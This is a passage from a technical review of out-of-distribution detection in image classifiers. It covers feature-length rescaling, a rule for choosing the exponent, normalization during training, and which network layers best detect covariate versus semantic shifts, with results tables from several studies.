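where the developer chooses the number $\beta$. The direction stays the same and the length becomes $\|z\|^{1-\beta}$. Setting $\beta=0$ leaves the features alone and $\beta=1$ gives unit length. The developer then fits the class means and the shared covariance to the rescaled features and scores new inputs as before.

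The table follows two feature vectors with lengths 20 and 40.

| $\beta$ | First length | Second length | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 400 | 1,600 | 4 |
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.71 |

Only the last column matters for an unregularized score, because multiplying all features by the same constant does not change the score. Negative values of $\beta$ exaggerate differences in length. Values above 1 reverse them, so the longest vector becomes the shortest.

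The exponent also sets how much length counts relative to direction. On raw features, a 10% change in length moves a feature vector about as far as a turn of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees). After rescaling, the change in length moves the vector $|1-\beta|$ times as far as the turn, which is half as far at $\beta=0.5$ and not at all at $\beta=1$.

### A rule that needs only ID data

Janiak and colleagues choose $\beta$ from two properties of the ID features. The first is local intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many directions the data fill in the neighbourhood of a typical point. Let $r_j(z)$ be the distance from $z$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. With $k=50$ neighbours, the estimate is

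$$\mathrm{LID}(z)=-\left[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j(z)}{r_k(z)}\right]^{-1}.$$

The estimate works because the number of points within a radius grows faster with that radius in more dimensions. The 25th neighbour is about half as far away as the 50th if the features lie along a line, and about 93% as far away if they fill ten dimensions. Averaging the estimate over the data gives $m(\beta)$.

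The second property is the slope of the within-class spectrum. It comes from sorting the eigenvalues of the shared covariance from largest to smallest and fitting a straight line to their logarithms, $\log\lambda_i\approx a+s\,i$. The size of the slope, $|s(\beta)|$, measures how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next. When $|s(\beta)|$ is 0.01, each eigenvalue is about 1% smaller than the one before, and over 768 features the variance falls by a factor of about 2,100.

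The rule multiplies the two and looks for a turning point:

1. Run held-out training inputs through the network once and store their features.
2. For each $\beta$ on a grid from −2 to 2, rescale the features and compute $P(\beta)=m(\beta)\,|s(\beta)|$.
3. Average the values of $P$ at the two ends of the grid.
4. Among the other grid values, choose the $\beta$ whose $P$ is farthest from that average. If none is clearly different from it, choose the $\beta$ with the highest $P$.

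Suppose $P$ is 0.30, 0.36, 0.45, 0.52 and 0.40 at $\beta=-2,-1,0,1,2$. The ends average 0.35, and the interior values differ from that by 0.01, 0.10 and 0.17, so the rule gives $\beta=1$, the peak of the curve. On a curve with a trough, it would give the lowest point. Janiak and colleagues found peaks for most models and troughs for some vision transformers.

The argument for choosing a turning point is mostly empirical. When Janiak and colleagues compared different models at $\beta=0$, those with a lower product detected OOD inputs better, yet within a single model the rule usually picks the highest product. They correctly point out that a pattern across models need not hold along one model's $\beta$ curve, but the preference for a peak still has no derivation.

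The choice also depends on where the grid ends. If $P$ rises steadily through 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the two end values average 3. Of the points between them, the second and fourth tie for farthest from that average, but neither is a turning point. The exception in step 4 doesn't apply because the differences are large. A developer should therefore plot the curve before trusting the result.

### What size and stretch explain

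To explain why $\beta$ matters, Janiak and colleagues use the two factors introduced earlier, size and stretch. Write $\delta$ for a rescaled feature vector's deviation from the nearest class mean, and $W$ for its stretch. The distance is $D=\|\delta\|^2\,W$, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Over ID inputs, this gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\log D)=\operatorname{Var}(\log\|\delta\|^2)+\operatorname{Var}(\log W)+2\operatorname{Cov}(\log\|\delta\|^2,\log W).$$

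The covariance term was negative in most of the tests because squared deviation and stretch tend to offset each other. For example, an input with a squared deviation of 100 and a stretch of 5 has a distance of 500, and so does one with a squared deviation of 400 and a stretch of 1.25. Making the deviations of ID inputs more similar in size may therefore not make their scores more similar, because the differences in stretch remain.

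Changing $\beta$ changes both the size of a deviation and its stretch. Multiplying a deviation by a constant leaves its stretch unchanged if the covariance stays fixed, but $\beta$ rescales each feature vector by a different amount. This changes the directions of the deviations, and the developer then fits a new covariance. The result depends on the network. As $\beta$ rose, the variance of the log score increased for a standard vision transformer and decreased for BEiTv2 and a model based on CLIP, a network pre-trained on images with captions.

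The decomposition is exact, but it describes only ID inputs, and a steady ID score is useful only if OOD inputs score differently. For Gaussian ID data with 768 features, the variance of $\log D$ is about $2/768=0.0026$, whether the OOD inputs lie far away or in the middle of a class.

It is also only weakly related to the selection rule. Janiak and colleagues predicted each model's variance curve from the logarithm of the local dimension, the slope, and a measure of how far the log spectrum departs from a straight line. The median rank correlation between prediction and curve was 0.54, with large differences between models, even though they had fitted the formula's coefficients to the same curves. The relative distance has no single decomposition of this kind, because each of its two terms has its own size and stretch.

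### How much the rule gains

Janiak and colleagues tested the rule with ImageNet as ID data and the same five OOD datasets as the 44-model study by Müller and Hein. Their main comparison has 12 vision transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet's thousand classes. A larger set adds nine models, four of which were not fine-tuned this way. The table shows FPR95 in percent, averaged over the five OOD datasets.

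| Score | Scaling | 12 models | 21 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | None ($\beta=0$) | 37.2 | 40.4 |
| Plain distance | Unit length ($\beta=1$) | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| Plain distance | Chosen by the rule | 35.3 | 37.2 |
| Relative distance | None ($\beta=0$) | 37.2 | 38.3 |
| Relative distance | Unit length ($\beta=1$) | 36.1 | 37.5 |
| Relative distance | Chosen by the rule | 35.8 | 37.3 |

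The rule improved on unit length by an average of 0.7 points across the 12 models, and two models account for about 70% of that improvement. Both are vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k with a recipe called augreg, which combines data augmentation and regularization. Unit length raised their FPR95 by about 3 points compared with unscaled features, while the rule gave results within 0.1 points of unscaled features. On the other ten models, the rule improved on unit length by an average of only 0.2 points.

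Intermediate exponents add little, so the rule is mainly useful for deciding whether to normalize at all. Picking the better of $\beta=0$ and $\beta=1$ for each model would give an average of 35.5% for the 12 models and 37.3% for the 21, almost as good as the rule's 35.3% and 37.2%. However, that choice would require OOD test results, which the rule doesn't use.

The rule beat both fixed settings on ten of the 21 models, tied with the better one on four, and did worse than at least one of them on the other seven. The worst case was the large version of EVA02, where FPR95 was 40.2% with the rule, 37.8% at unit length and 37.0% without scaling.

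No fixed exponent would solve the problem either. Janiak and colleagues searched from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25 for the $\beta$ with the lowest FPR95. The best values varied widely between models and between OOD datasets, and some were negative. A detector normally uses one $\beta$ for every input, and the best value for one kind of OOD input may be poor for another.

### Why the 44-model study found a larger gain

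Scaling features to unit length lowered average FPR95 by 7.6 points in Müller and Hein's study, compared with 1.2 points on the 12 models here. The choice of models explains part of the gap. All 12 are standard vision transformers, while Müller and Hein's 44 models also include ConvNeXt, ResNet and EfficientNet networks, an MLP-Mixer, and Swin transformers, which process an image at several scales.

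Müller and Hein's individual results show how much the choice of models matters. The average gain was 5.3 points for their 24 standard vision transformers and 10.2 points for the other 20 models. One ResNet-50, trained with a contrastive method that pulls images of the same class together, improved from 95.5% to 44.5%. Excluding it, the average gain over the remaining 43 models was 6.5 points. The choice also matters in Janiak and colleagues' study, where the nine models added for the larger comparison gained 4.7 points on average.

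Differences in the model lists can't fully explain the discrepancy, because nine transformers appear in both studies under matching names. On these nine, scaling features to unit length lowered average FPR95 by 4.3 points in Müller and Hein's tests (from 35.5% to 31.2%), but by only 1.1 points in those of Janiak and colleagues (from 36.5% to 35.4%).

The two set-ups must therefore differ. Janiak and colleagues report classification accuracies 0.8 to 6.5 points lower for all nine models. For the base-size EVA02, they report an accuracy of 82.2%, compared with the other group's 88.7%, and an FPR95 without normalization of 40.8%, compared with 25.5%. The two groups may have used different versions of some models, prepared the images differently, or measured accuracy in different ways. The figures aren't enough to tell which, so neither average reliably predicts the result for a new network.

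### Is the rule worth using?

Computing time is a minor consideration. The developer can run the held-out inputs through the network once and reuse the stored features for every value of $\beta$. A grid from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25 has 17 values, each requiring a nearest-neighbour search and the eigenvalues of one covariance matrix. Once $\beta$ is fixed, rescaling a new input takes almost no time.

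The rule's larger drawback is that it adds a component someone has to check and maintain, for an average gain of less than one point. It makes sense to test $\beta=0$ and $\beta=1$ first, on shifts that resemble the expected ones, and to use one of them if it is clearly better than the other. The rule is most helpful when no suitable OOD inputs are available, provided its curve has a clear turning point.

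### Normalizing while the network trains

All of this assumes that someone else has already trained the network. A developer who controls training can put normalization inside the network, just before the final classifying step. The main experiments with this idea date from 2022 to 2024 and used small images. They are mainly of historical interest, because they don't show that the gains carry over to today's large pre-trained models.

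*Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) added this normalization step to DDU, which fits a separate Gaussian to each class. In neural collapse, which appears when a classifier trains for a long time, the features of each class contract towards their mean, and the class means become equally long and as far apart in angle as possible. Normalization makes the lengths equal from the start, so the network can separate the classes only by angle. After 60 epochs (passes through the training data), the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was about 0.15 to 0.17 with normalization and 2.0 to 2.7 without it.

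The table compares normalized networks with DDU's usual 350 epochs of training. Each row covers 15 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and AUROC is in percent.

| Network | Training | SVHN, mean | SVHN, worst network | CIFAR-100, mean | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard, 350 epochs | 91.5 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 93.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Unit length, 60 epochs | 93.8 | 92.4 | 88.1 | 92.7 |
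| ResNet-50 | Standard, 350 epochs | 95.5 | 90.3 | 87.1 | 93.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Unit length, 100 epochs | 94.5 | 92.7 | 89.4 | 94.1 |

Normalization improved the worst networks most, with less than a third of the training. To test whether collapse itself was responsible, the experimenters took networks after 50 epochs of standard training and trained them directly on measures of collapse. AUROC rose by 3.8 points within two epochs, compared with 0.8 points for networks that continued with standard training. After about five epochs, however, nearly all the networks trained for collapse fell below their peak AUROC, so more collapse was not always better. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* finds that stronger collapse in a layer improves OOD detection but makes the layer's features less useful on new kinds of data.

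### When the removed length becomes the score

DDU with normalization discards the feature vector's length during both training and testing. Other methods normalize only for classification and use the original length to detect OOD inputs. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, flag an input as OOD when its feature vector is short, which takes two extra lines of code and no Gaussian.

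Their explanation starts from the training loss $L$, the quantity that training tries to reduce. If the classifier sees only $z/\|z\|$, then making $z$ longer leaves the loss unchanged. The gradient of the loss therefore has no component along $z$:

$$\Big\langle \frac{\partial L}{\partial z},\,z\Big\rangle=0.$$

A training step against this gradient moves $z$ sideways, which makes it slightly longer by Pythagoras' theorem. A vector of length 10 that moves 1 unit sideways ends up with length $\sqrt{101}\approx10.05$. Haas and colleagues argue that common visual patterns cause many updates in a consistent direction, so inputs that contain them end up with long feature vectors. The features that changed most during training were the longest at the end, which is consistent with this argument, but Haas and colleagues leave the exact cause open.

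Standard training works against such a signal because the loss is lowest when all feature vectors have the same length. Haas and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-18 gave CIFAR-10 photographs, house numbers and pure noise nearly the same average length. Normalization during training equalizes the lengths for the network, so the lengths before normalization can vary with how familiar the input is.

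When length alone was the score for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, normalization raised AUROC from 77.8% to 97.4% for house numbers and from 81.0% to 88.7% for CIFAR-100. The benefit was less reliable with harder training data. On a ResNet-18 trained on the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, AUROC rose from 65.7% to 85.4% for house numbers but fell from 63.5% to 62.0% for CIFAR-100, and classification accuracy dropped from 46.5% to 39.9%.

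*T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the length less directly. It trains the network and classifies inputs using normalized features multiplied by a constant. To score an input, it skips the normalization and computes a standard measure such as the highest class probability. A short feature vector then gives class scores that are close together, so the highest probability is low.

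The next table gives their results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. FPR95 is in percent, averaged over the OOD datasets. LogitNorm is an earlier method that rescales the class scores rather than the features during training.

| Training method | Average ID length | Average OOD length | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.16 | 5.43 | 53.4 |
| LogitNorm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 22.1 |
| T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.15 | 19.7 |

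When Regmi and colleagues normalized the features for scoring as well, FPR95 rose from 19.7% to 48.7%, which cancelled most of the improvement. On CIFAR-100 the method helped less, lowering FPR95 from 78.9% to 68.2%.

Müller and Hein gained by discarding length, which seems to contradict this finding, but they studied different networks. In their pre-trained models, OOD inputs do not always have shorter features, and the detector can miss those that do. In networks trained with normalization, a short feature vector is evidence that the input is unfamiliar. A Gaussian score may still make poor use of that evidence. In one of Haas and colleagues' networks, the lengths of training features ranged from under 10 to over 40, and a covariance fitted to such features would give little weight to differences in length.

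Normalizing during training can also make the covariance harder to estimate. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) found that LogitNorm left many feature directions with almost no variance. Estimation errors affect the score most in those directions.

Before discarding length, a developer should check whether the network normalized its features or class scores during training. If it did, the original length is worth testing as a separate score alongside the Gaussian one.

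## Which layer detects which kind of shift

Most of the detectors described so far use features from the last hidden layer. A common claim is that this layer is the right one for detecting semantic novelty, while early layers are better for detecting covariate shift. If this were reliable, a developer could choose a layer based on the kind of shift they expect, without testing on OOD examples.

### Why depth could matter

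In a convolutional image network, each value in an early layer depends on a small patch of the image and reflects properties such as edges, colour, contrast and fine texture. Blur or sensor noise changes these in almost every patch. Later layers combine patches into larger patterns, and training adjusts them only to help tell the classes apart. A classifier of cats and dogs does better if a dark and a bright photograph of the same dog have similar features, so the effect of brightness should fade with depth. In later layers, the features of each class also cluster more tightly and the classes lie further apart, which leaves empty space where the features of an unfamiliar object can fall.

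Suppose an early layer has 64 features, a late layer has 512, and a single Gaussian describes the ID features in each. A new camera moves the early features by five standard deviations along one direction, but the late ones by only one. A new class lies one standard deviation from the ID mean in the early layer and eight in the late one. Treating the distances as roughly normal gives these AUROCs:

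| Layer | New camera | New class |
|---|---|---|
| Early, 64 features | 91% | 52% |
| Late, 512 features | 51% | 91% |

A layer's width affects detection, as does what its features encode. If the new camera moved the late features by the full five standard deviations, the late layer's AUROC would be only 71%, because it has eight times as many features adding their ordinary variation to the distance. Convolutional networks usually get wider with depth, so an early layer can detect a shift better for this reason alone.

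Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, give a more formal argument. Write $z^{(1)}, z^{(2)}, \dots$ for the outputs of successive layers and $H$ for entropy, a measure of how much information a quantity carries. In a network with no randomness,

$$H(x)\;\ge\;H(z^{(1)})\;\ge\;H(z^{(2)})\;\ge\;\dots$$

A layer cannot restore a distinction that an earlier layer has removed. If a blurred and a sharp photograph have identical features at layer 10, they also have identical features at layer 11. Postels and colleagues infer from this that densities from early layers should flag more inputs than those from later layers.

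The inequality supports only the first half of the claim. Early layers also hold all the class information that late layers hold, so late layers must detect new classes better because they arrange that information in compact clusters that a Gaussian can describe. Pooled early features, however, don't necessarily hold all of this information. Averaging over the image records how much of each kind of edge is present but not where, and the positions may distinguish two objects.

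### Where the claim comes from

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* appears to be the first work to build a feature-density score on this division. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) aims to flag new classes while tolerating familiar ones under changed conditions. It assumes that the features consist of a semantic part $z_s$ and a non-semantic part $z_n$ that are independent of each other, so that $p(z)=p(z_s)\,p(z_n)$ and

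$$\log p(z_s)=\log p(z)-\log p(z_n).$$

The score is $\log p(z) - \log p(z_n)$, where $p(z)$ comes from a Gaussian mixture on top-layer features and $p(z_n)$ from simple statistics of low-level features. If fog lowers $\log p(z)$ by 30 and $\log p(z_n)$ by 28, the score falls by only 2 and the detector accepts the image. A new class photographed in clear weather might lower them by 30 and 1, so the score would fall by 29. The subtraction resembles the relative Mahalanobis distance, with low-level statistics as the background model.

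This claim is weaker than the common one, because the top layer is supposed to reflect both kinds of shift and only the low-level statistics are specific to one kind. The independence assumption is also doubtful. Polar bears, for example, usually appear against snow, so colour and contrast carry information about class.

### Chest X-rays scored after every operation

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, computed a separate Gaussian score after every module of a ResNet-18, using chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. A module here is a single convolution, batch normalization, ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), residual addition or pooling step. For each score, they pooled the module's features and took the distance to the nearest class mean, with a separate covariance for each class.

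In the first experiments, the network distinguished enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs. The OOD images were held-out X-rays with an artificial mark at a random position. Grey squares covering 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the image were easiest to detect in earlier layers, and larger squares were easier to detect than smaller ones. Detection was poor at the last hidden layer. A white ring was easiest to detect at a different depth from the square. Neither mark changes the diagnosis, so both are covariate shifts, and the claim can't explain why their best depths differ.

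AUROC was generally higher after a ReLU than after the convolution and batch normalization just before it. The linear invariance of the Mahalanobis distance helps explain this. Batch normalization in a trained network only rescales and shifts each feature, so an unregularized distance is the same before and after it. A convolution followed by averaging over the image is also nearly linear in the averaged input. ReLU is nonlinear and can preserve differences that averaging would cancel. If the two edges of a square give a feature the values 3 and −3, their average is 0, the same as for a blank area, but after ReLU the values are 3 and 0 and their average is 1.5.

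Anthony and Kamnitsas then tested real differences between patients. They labelled half of CheXpert's frontal scans by hand for pacemakers and other devices, and trained networks to recognize fluid around the lungs. In one test, the training scans contained no devices and the OOD scans contained pacemakers. In the other, the training scans came only from men and the OOD scans only from women, and none of the scans contained devices. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over five splits of the data.

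| Network | OOD scans | Highest class probability | Last hidden layer | Best module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Pacemakers | 58.4 | 57.1 | 75.1 (module 51) |
| ResNet-18 | Unseen sex | 57.0 | 55.6 | 72.2 (module 44) |
| VGG-16 | Pacemakers | 58.3 | 55.8 | 76.4 (module 40) |
| VGG-16 | Unseen sex | 56.6 | 55.2 | 76.3 (module 43) |

Using the best module instead of the last hidden layer gained 17 to 21 points. These figures are upper limits for a single layer, because Anthony and Kamnitsas picked each best module by its results on the OOD scans themselves.

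The results are strong evidence against relying on the last hidden layer but only weak evidence for using early ones. ResNet-18 has four stages, separated by steps that reduce the image's resolution. Module 44 is in the third stage and module 51 in the fourth, so the 18-point loss on pacemakers occurs within the final stage. Detection peaks later for pacemakers than for unseen sex in ResNet-18, but earlier in VGG-16, so neither shift has a fixed depth at which it is best detected.

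A two-class classifier may be an extreme case. It can solve its task with very few distinctions, so its last hidden layer may retain less other information about the input than the last hidden layer of a thousand-class network.

### Shallow and deep densities on small photographs

Postels and colleagues measured Gaussian-mixture densities at several depths of a ResNet-18, after reducing the features with PCA. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over five training runs. STL-10 is a photograph dataset that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Layer 34 is the output layer, which has only ten values, one per class.

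| Training data | OOD inputs | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Added noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 90.3 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Rotated by 90° | 61.5 | 64.6 | 68.9 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 4.2 | 2.9 | 9.1 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 79.0 | 87.1 | 82.1 | 65.1 |
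| CIFAR-10 | Added noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 68.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotated by 90° | 55.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 75.7 |

Noise fits the claim that early layers detect covariate shift better than late ones. So does STL-10 with the CIFAR-10 network, since most STL-10 images show familiar classes in a different photographic style. Rotation is also a covariate shift, but the first layer barely detects it and the last layer detects it best. Postels and colleagues explain that early convolutional features describe small patches, which change little when the whole image is rotated. Their experiment with a fully connected network, where each first-layer unit receives the entire image, supports this explanation. After training on handwritten digits, the network's first layer detected rotated digits best, at 97.8%, compared with 93.5% at layer 10.

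New classes do not consistently favour late layers either. With the network trained on house numbers, layer 1 detected CIFAR-10 photographs almost perfectly. With the network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the same layer had an AUROC of 4.2%, far worse than guessing, because it nearly always rated a house number as more familiar than a CIFAR-10 image. A density gives this result when the OOD features vary less than the ID features and lie close to the ID mean. For example, if the features have 100 dimensions and the OOD inputs share the ID mean but have half the standard deviation, their average squared distance from the mean is 25, compared with 100 for ID inputs. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 95.8%, but the reversed score would accept noise.

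Postels and colleagues also increased the changes gradually, rotating digits in steps of 20 degrees and adding increasing noise to images of house numbers. Densities from shallow layers flagged the altered images at smaller changes. Densities from deep layers behaved more like established uncertainty methods, such as ensembles, whose scores rise as the classifier loses accuracy. The better choice depends on the detector's purpose. A hospital that wants to know when a scanner has changed needs the early warning, but a detector meant to catch unreliable predictions should not flag a slight blur that doesn't affect them.

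### Does training explain the weak late layers?

Mukhoti and colleagues object that Postels and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues in 2018, used networks with unconstrained feature spaces. Such networks are vulnerable to feature collapse, so a poor result from a deep layer may reflect the network's training rather than the layer's depth. As evidence, they cite the 74% for house numbers against CIFAR-10 in the table above, where DDU reached 97.9%.

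That comparison is confounded because DDU used a larger network and read its last convolutional layer instead of ten output values. Plain softmax entropy reached 94.4% on the same type of network without DDU's constraints, so constraining the features can't account for most of the gap. Mukhoti and colleagues also tested DDU on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but they compared it with other methods, not with earlier layers.

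Better evidence for the objection comes from Postels and colleagues' own work. They added a second goal to training, which was to reconstruct the input image from a hidden layer:

$$L = L_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2,$$

where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. This penalizes the network for discarding visual detail. As $\lambda$ grew, AUROC at that layer rose, both for clothing images shown to a digit classifier and for STL-10 images shown to a house-number classifier. The gain appeared even at small values of $\lambda$ that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. How quickly detail disappears with depth is therefore partly a result of training, and a best layer found on one network may not be best on another with the same architecture.

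### Changed conditions in the last layers

Studies that don't use Gaussian scores can show where features change, but not where a Gaussian detector will work best. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) compared the means and variances of features for clean and corrupted ImageNet photographs across a ResNet-50. Averaged over corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, the differences were largest in both the early and the late layers that reduce resolution. Replacing the network's stored means and variances with those of the corrupted images raised accuracy on those images from 39.2% to 50.7%.

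A difference between averages may be hard to detect in a single image. If a corruption moves a feature's mean by 0.2 standard deviations, the shift is clear across 50,000 images, but scoring single images by that feature would give an AUROC of only 56%.

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, found some changes to be most visible near the end. They studied subpopulation shift, in which groups that are rare in training, such as blond men in a collection of celebrity portraits, become common in use. For each group and layer they computed

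$$\text{sensitivity}=\left|\,1-\frac{\text{average distance from training to test points}}{\text{average distance between training points}}\,\right|,$$

using squared Euclidean distance. If training points are 10 apart on average and test points are 13 from them, the sensitivity is 0.3. For rare groups, it was clearly higher at the last hidden layer than at intermediate ones. Uselis and Oh report similar results for changes to the input such as noise.

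The work aimed to improve classification, for which low sensitivity is an advantage. Linear classifiers trained on ID data reached 82.0% accuracy on the worst-classified group of portraits when they used the best intermediate layer, compared with 56.0% when they used the last hidden layer. Detection benefits from high sensitivity, so the last hidden layer would be the one to use. However, the sensitivity may partly measure memorization. A network that has memorized its few training examples from a rare group will place new members of the group farther away, even if their appearance has not changed.

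### How the best layer varies

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compares layers of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder per layer to re-encode the layer's output as a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, in which each non-zero entry ideally stands for one recognizable concept. They scored each image by the cosine similarity between its list and the average list for its predicted class.

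Of four OOD datasets examined layer by layer, two fit the claim that earlier layers better detect covariate shift and later layers better detect semantic novelty. Corrupted ImageNet photographs were easier to detect in earlier layers, and the unfamiliar objects in NINCO were easiest to detect in the final layer. The other two do not fit. Textures, which contains close-up photographs of surfaces, counts as semantic novelty but was easier to detect in earlier layers. ImageNet-R shows familiar classes as paintings, cartoons and sculptures, which is a covariate shift, but it was easiest to detect in the final layer. All four results make sense if the spatial scale of the change matters more than whether it is classed as covariate or semantic. Corruptions and surfaces differ from ordinary photographs in small patches. NINCO's photographs look much like ImageNet's from patch to patch, and a cartoon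 alters outlines and proportions as well as texture.

Averaging the similarity over several layers detected both kinds of shift. On the datasets with new classes, its average AUROC was 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for the plain Mahalanobis distance and 89.0% for the relative distance. Adding intermediate layers also helped a nearest-neighbour score but sometimes made the relative Mahalanobis distance worse, possibly because the class means agree in most directions early in a network and the relative distance cancels those directions. It may therefore remove the signal that makes early layers useful for detecting covariate shift, so the plain distance is a better starting point for an early layer.

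The best layer depends on the network as well as the dataset. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) scored seven families of image models layer by layer, using the confidence of the predicted class. Most did best at or near the final layer. The exceptions included a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, which improved at some early layers, and DINOv2, whose FPR95 dropped at layer 3. This method puts early layers at a disadvantage because it passes their features through a final step trained only on the last layer's output. For ResNets, whose early layers have a different number of features, it first applies a random linear map. A Gaussian fitted separately to each layer avoids this problem, so the weak early-layer results may not apply to it.

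In *Not All Layers Are Equal*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026) used test labels to find, for each image, which layers of CLIP best separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs when combined with the final layer. In the transformer with patches 16 pixels wide, these were often early and middle layers, especially for textures, while in the version with 32-pixel patches they were mostly late layers. Each 32-pixel patch covers four times the area, so the same layer number does not refer to the same level of detail in both versions.

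Corruption can also change which layers detect new classes. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same corruption to familiar CIFAR-100 images and unfamiliar scene photographs. They then compared each image's distance to an average familiar feature vector and an average unfamiliar one. Gaussian noise made the two sets harder to separate in late layers, while blur had this effect in early layers. A late layer that detects new objects well in clean photographs may therefore be a poor choice for images from a noisy camera.

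### Test sets mix the two shifts

Part of the disagreement comes from the datasets, because many standard tests mix the two shifts, as Wang and colleagues note. If an early layer of a CIFAR-10 network detects images of house numbers, it may be responding only to their colour, contrast and composition. In that case, the result would not show whether the layer can detect a new animal photographed with the same camera.

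In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure semantic and covariate shift separately. They split CLIP's image features into a semantic part and a covariate part, using text descriptions that varied either the object or the style. They then sorted images from outside the ImageNet classes into eight levels of each shift by their distance from the nearest ImageNet image in the corresponding part.

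For a Mahalanobis detector on a ResNet-50, AUROC rose by an average of 3.5 points per level of semantic shift and fell by about 2 points per level of covariate shift. Unusual appearance therefore made new classes harder to detect, perhaps because it interfered with the features that represent objects. On generated images with much stronger style changes, such as paper cut-outs, many detectors improved as the covariate shift grew. Appearance can help or hurt detection on a new-class test set, depending on how far it departs from the training data. Long and colleagues compared detectors, not layers, and their grading depends on how cleanly CLIP's features divide into semantic and covariate parts.

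A shift can be hard to classify as covariate or semantic. A pacemaker is a new object in the image, but it does not change the network's two possible diagnoses. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) adds a third category, contextual shift. It also treats implants and patient sex as properties of the patient group, separate from image quality and the class of the target. On that view, Anthony and Kamnitsas's two real tests show that the best depth varies, but they do not compare covariate shift with semantic novelty.

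A cleaner experiment, which none of the studies above ran, would test familiar and new classes under both familiar and changed conditions and apply the same Gaussian score at every layer.

### How far the claim holds

The tendency of early layers to detect low-level shifts holds best for convolutional networks and for changes that affect small patches throughout the image. Gaussian densities fitted to early layers detected added noise almost perfectly. Gaussian scores provide less support for the claim that late layers are better at detecting new classes. The clearest evidence for that claim is a result on NINCO, which comes from a cosine score on sparse codes.

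The size of the visual pattern that changes is a better guide to layer choice than the kind of shift. For noise, altered contrast or an unfamiliar surface, an early layer is a sensible first choice. For rotations, drawings of familiar objects, or new objects photographed in the usual way, a late layer is more promising, though not necessarily the last hidden one. These are only starting points, because in the chest X-rays, two artificial marks of the same general kind had different best depths, and two real shifts swapped order when the network changed.

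## Picking one layer or combining several

The best depth varies with the shift and the network, so a builder must either choose one layer by some rule or combine several. Both approaches start by extracting usable feature vectors from the inner layers.

### Extracting features from inner layers

A network computes every layer's output on the way to its prediction, so reading ten layers takes a single pass, just as reading one does. But the raw outputs of convolutional layers are too large for a full covariance matrix. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) gives the example of a ResNet-50 layer that produces 131,072 values for one small CIFAR-10 image. Its covariance matrix would have 17 billion entries and take up 69 gigabytes. Average pooling, which Lee and colleagues use, reduces each layer's output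 to a few hundred or a few thousand numbers.

Jimenez and Katzfuss keep some of the spatial information that pooling discards. For each feature, they estimate how its values at different positions vary together, ignoring correlations between features. They then apply a Tucker decomposition, which extends PCA to tables with more than two dimensions, and project the output onto a few directions across features and positions. They recommend computing the mean in one pass over the data and the covariance in a second, because updating both in the same pass gave poor covariance estimates. Using only part of the training data made little difference.

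Taking features after the ReLU also works better when scores are combined. When Anthony and Kamnitsas summed the scores within each stage of their chest X-ray networks, using only ReLU outputs improved pacemaker detection in every stage, by up to 4.6 points of AUROC. Anyone using these outputs should first remove features that are zero on all training images.

A vision transformer represents an image as a list of tokens, one vector for each patch, and many versions add a class token that feeds the final classifier. The class token is the natural choice at the last layer but a poor one near the input, where it starts out identical for every image and so has no variance. Averaging over the tokens avoids this problem. In language models that process text from left to right, the last token is another option, because only it can depend on the whole text.

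Each layer needs its own class means and covariance because its features differ in number and meaning from those of other layers. For the four stages of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 features, the class means and shared covariances total about 6.6 million numbers, or 27 megabytes. Wide layers also need more samples for a stable covariance. Ziomek and colleagues fit their covariances on 1% of the ImageNet training images, about 12,800, which gives only six images per feature in the widest layer of a ResNet-152.

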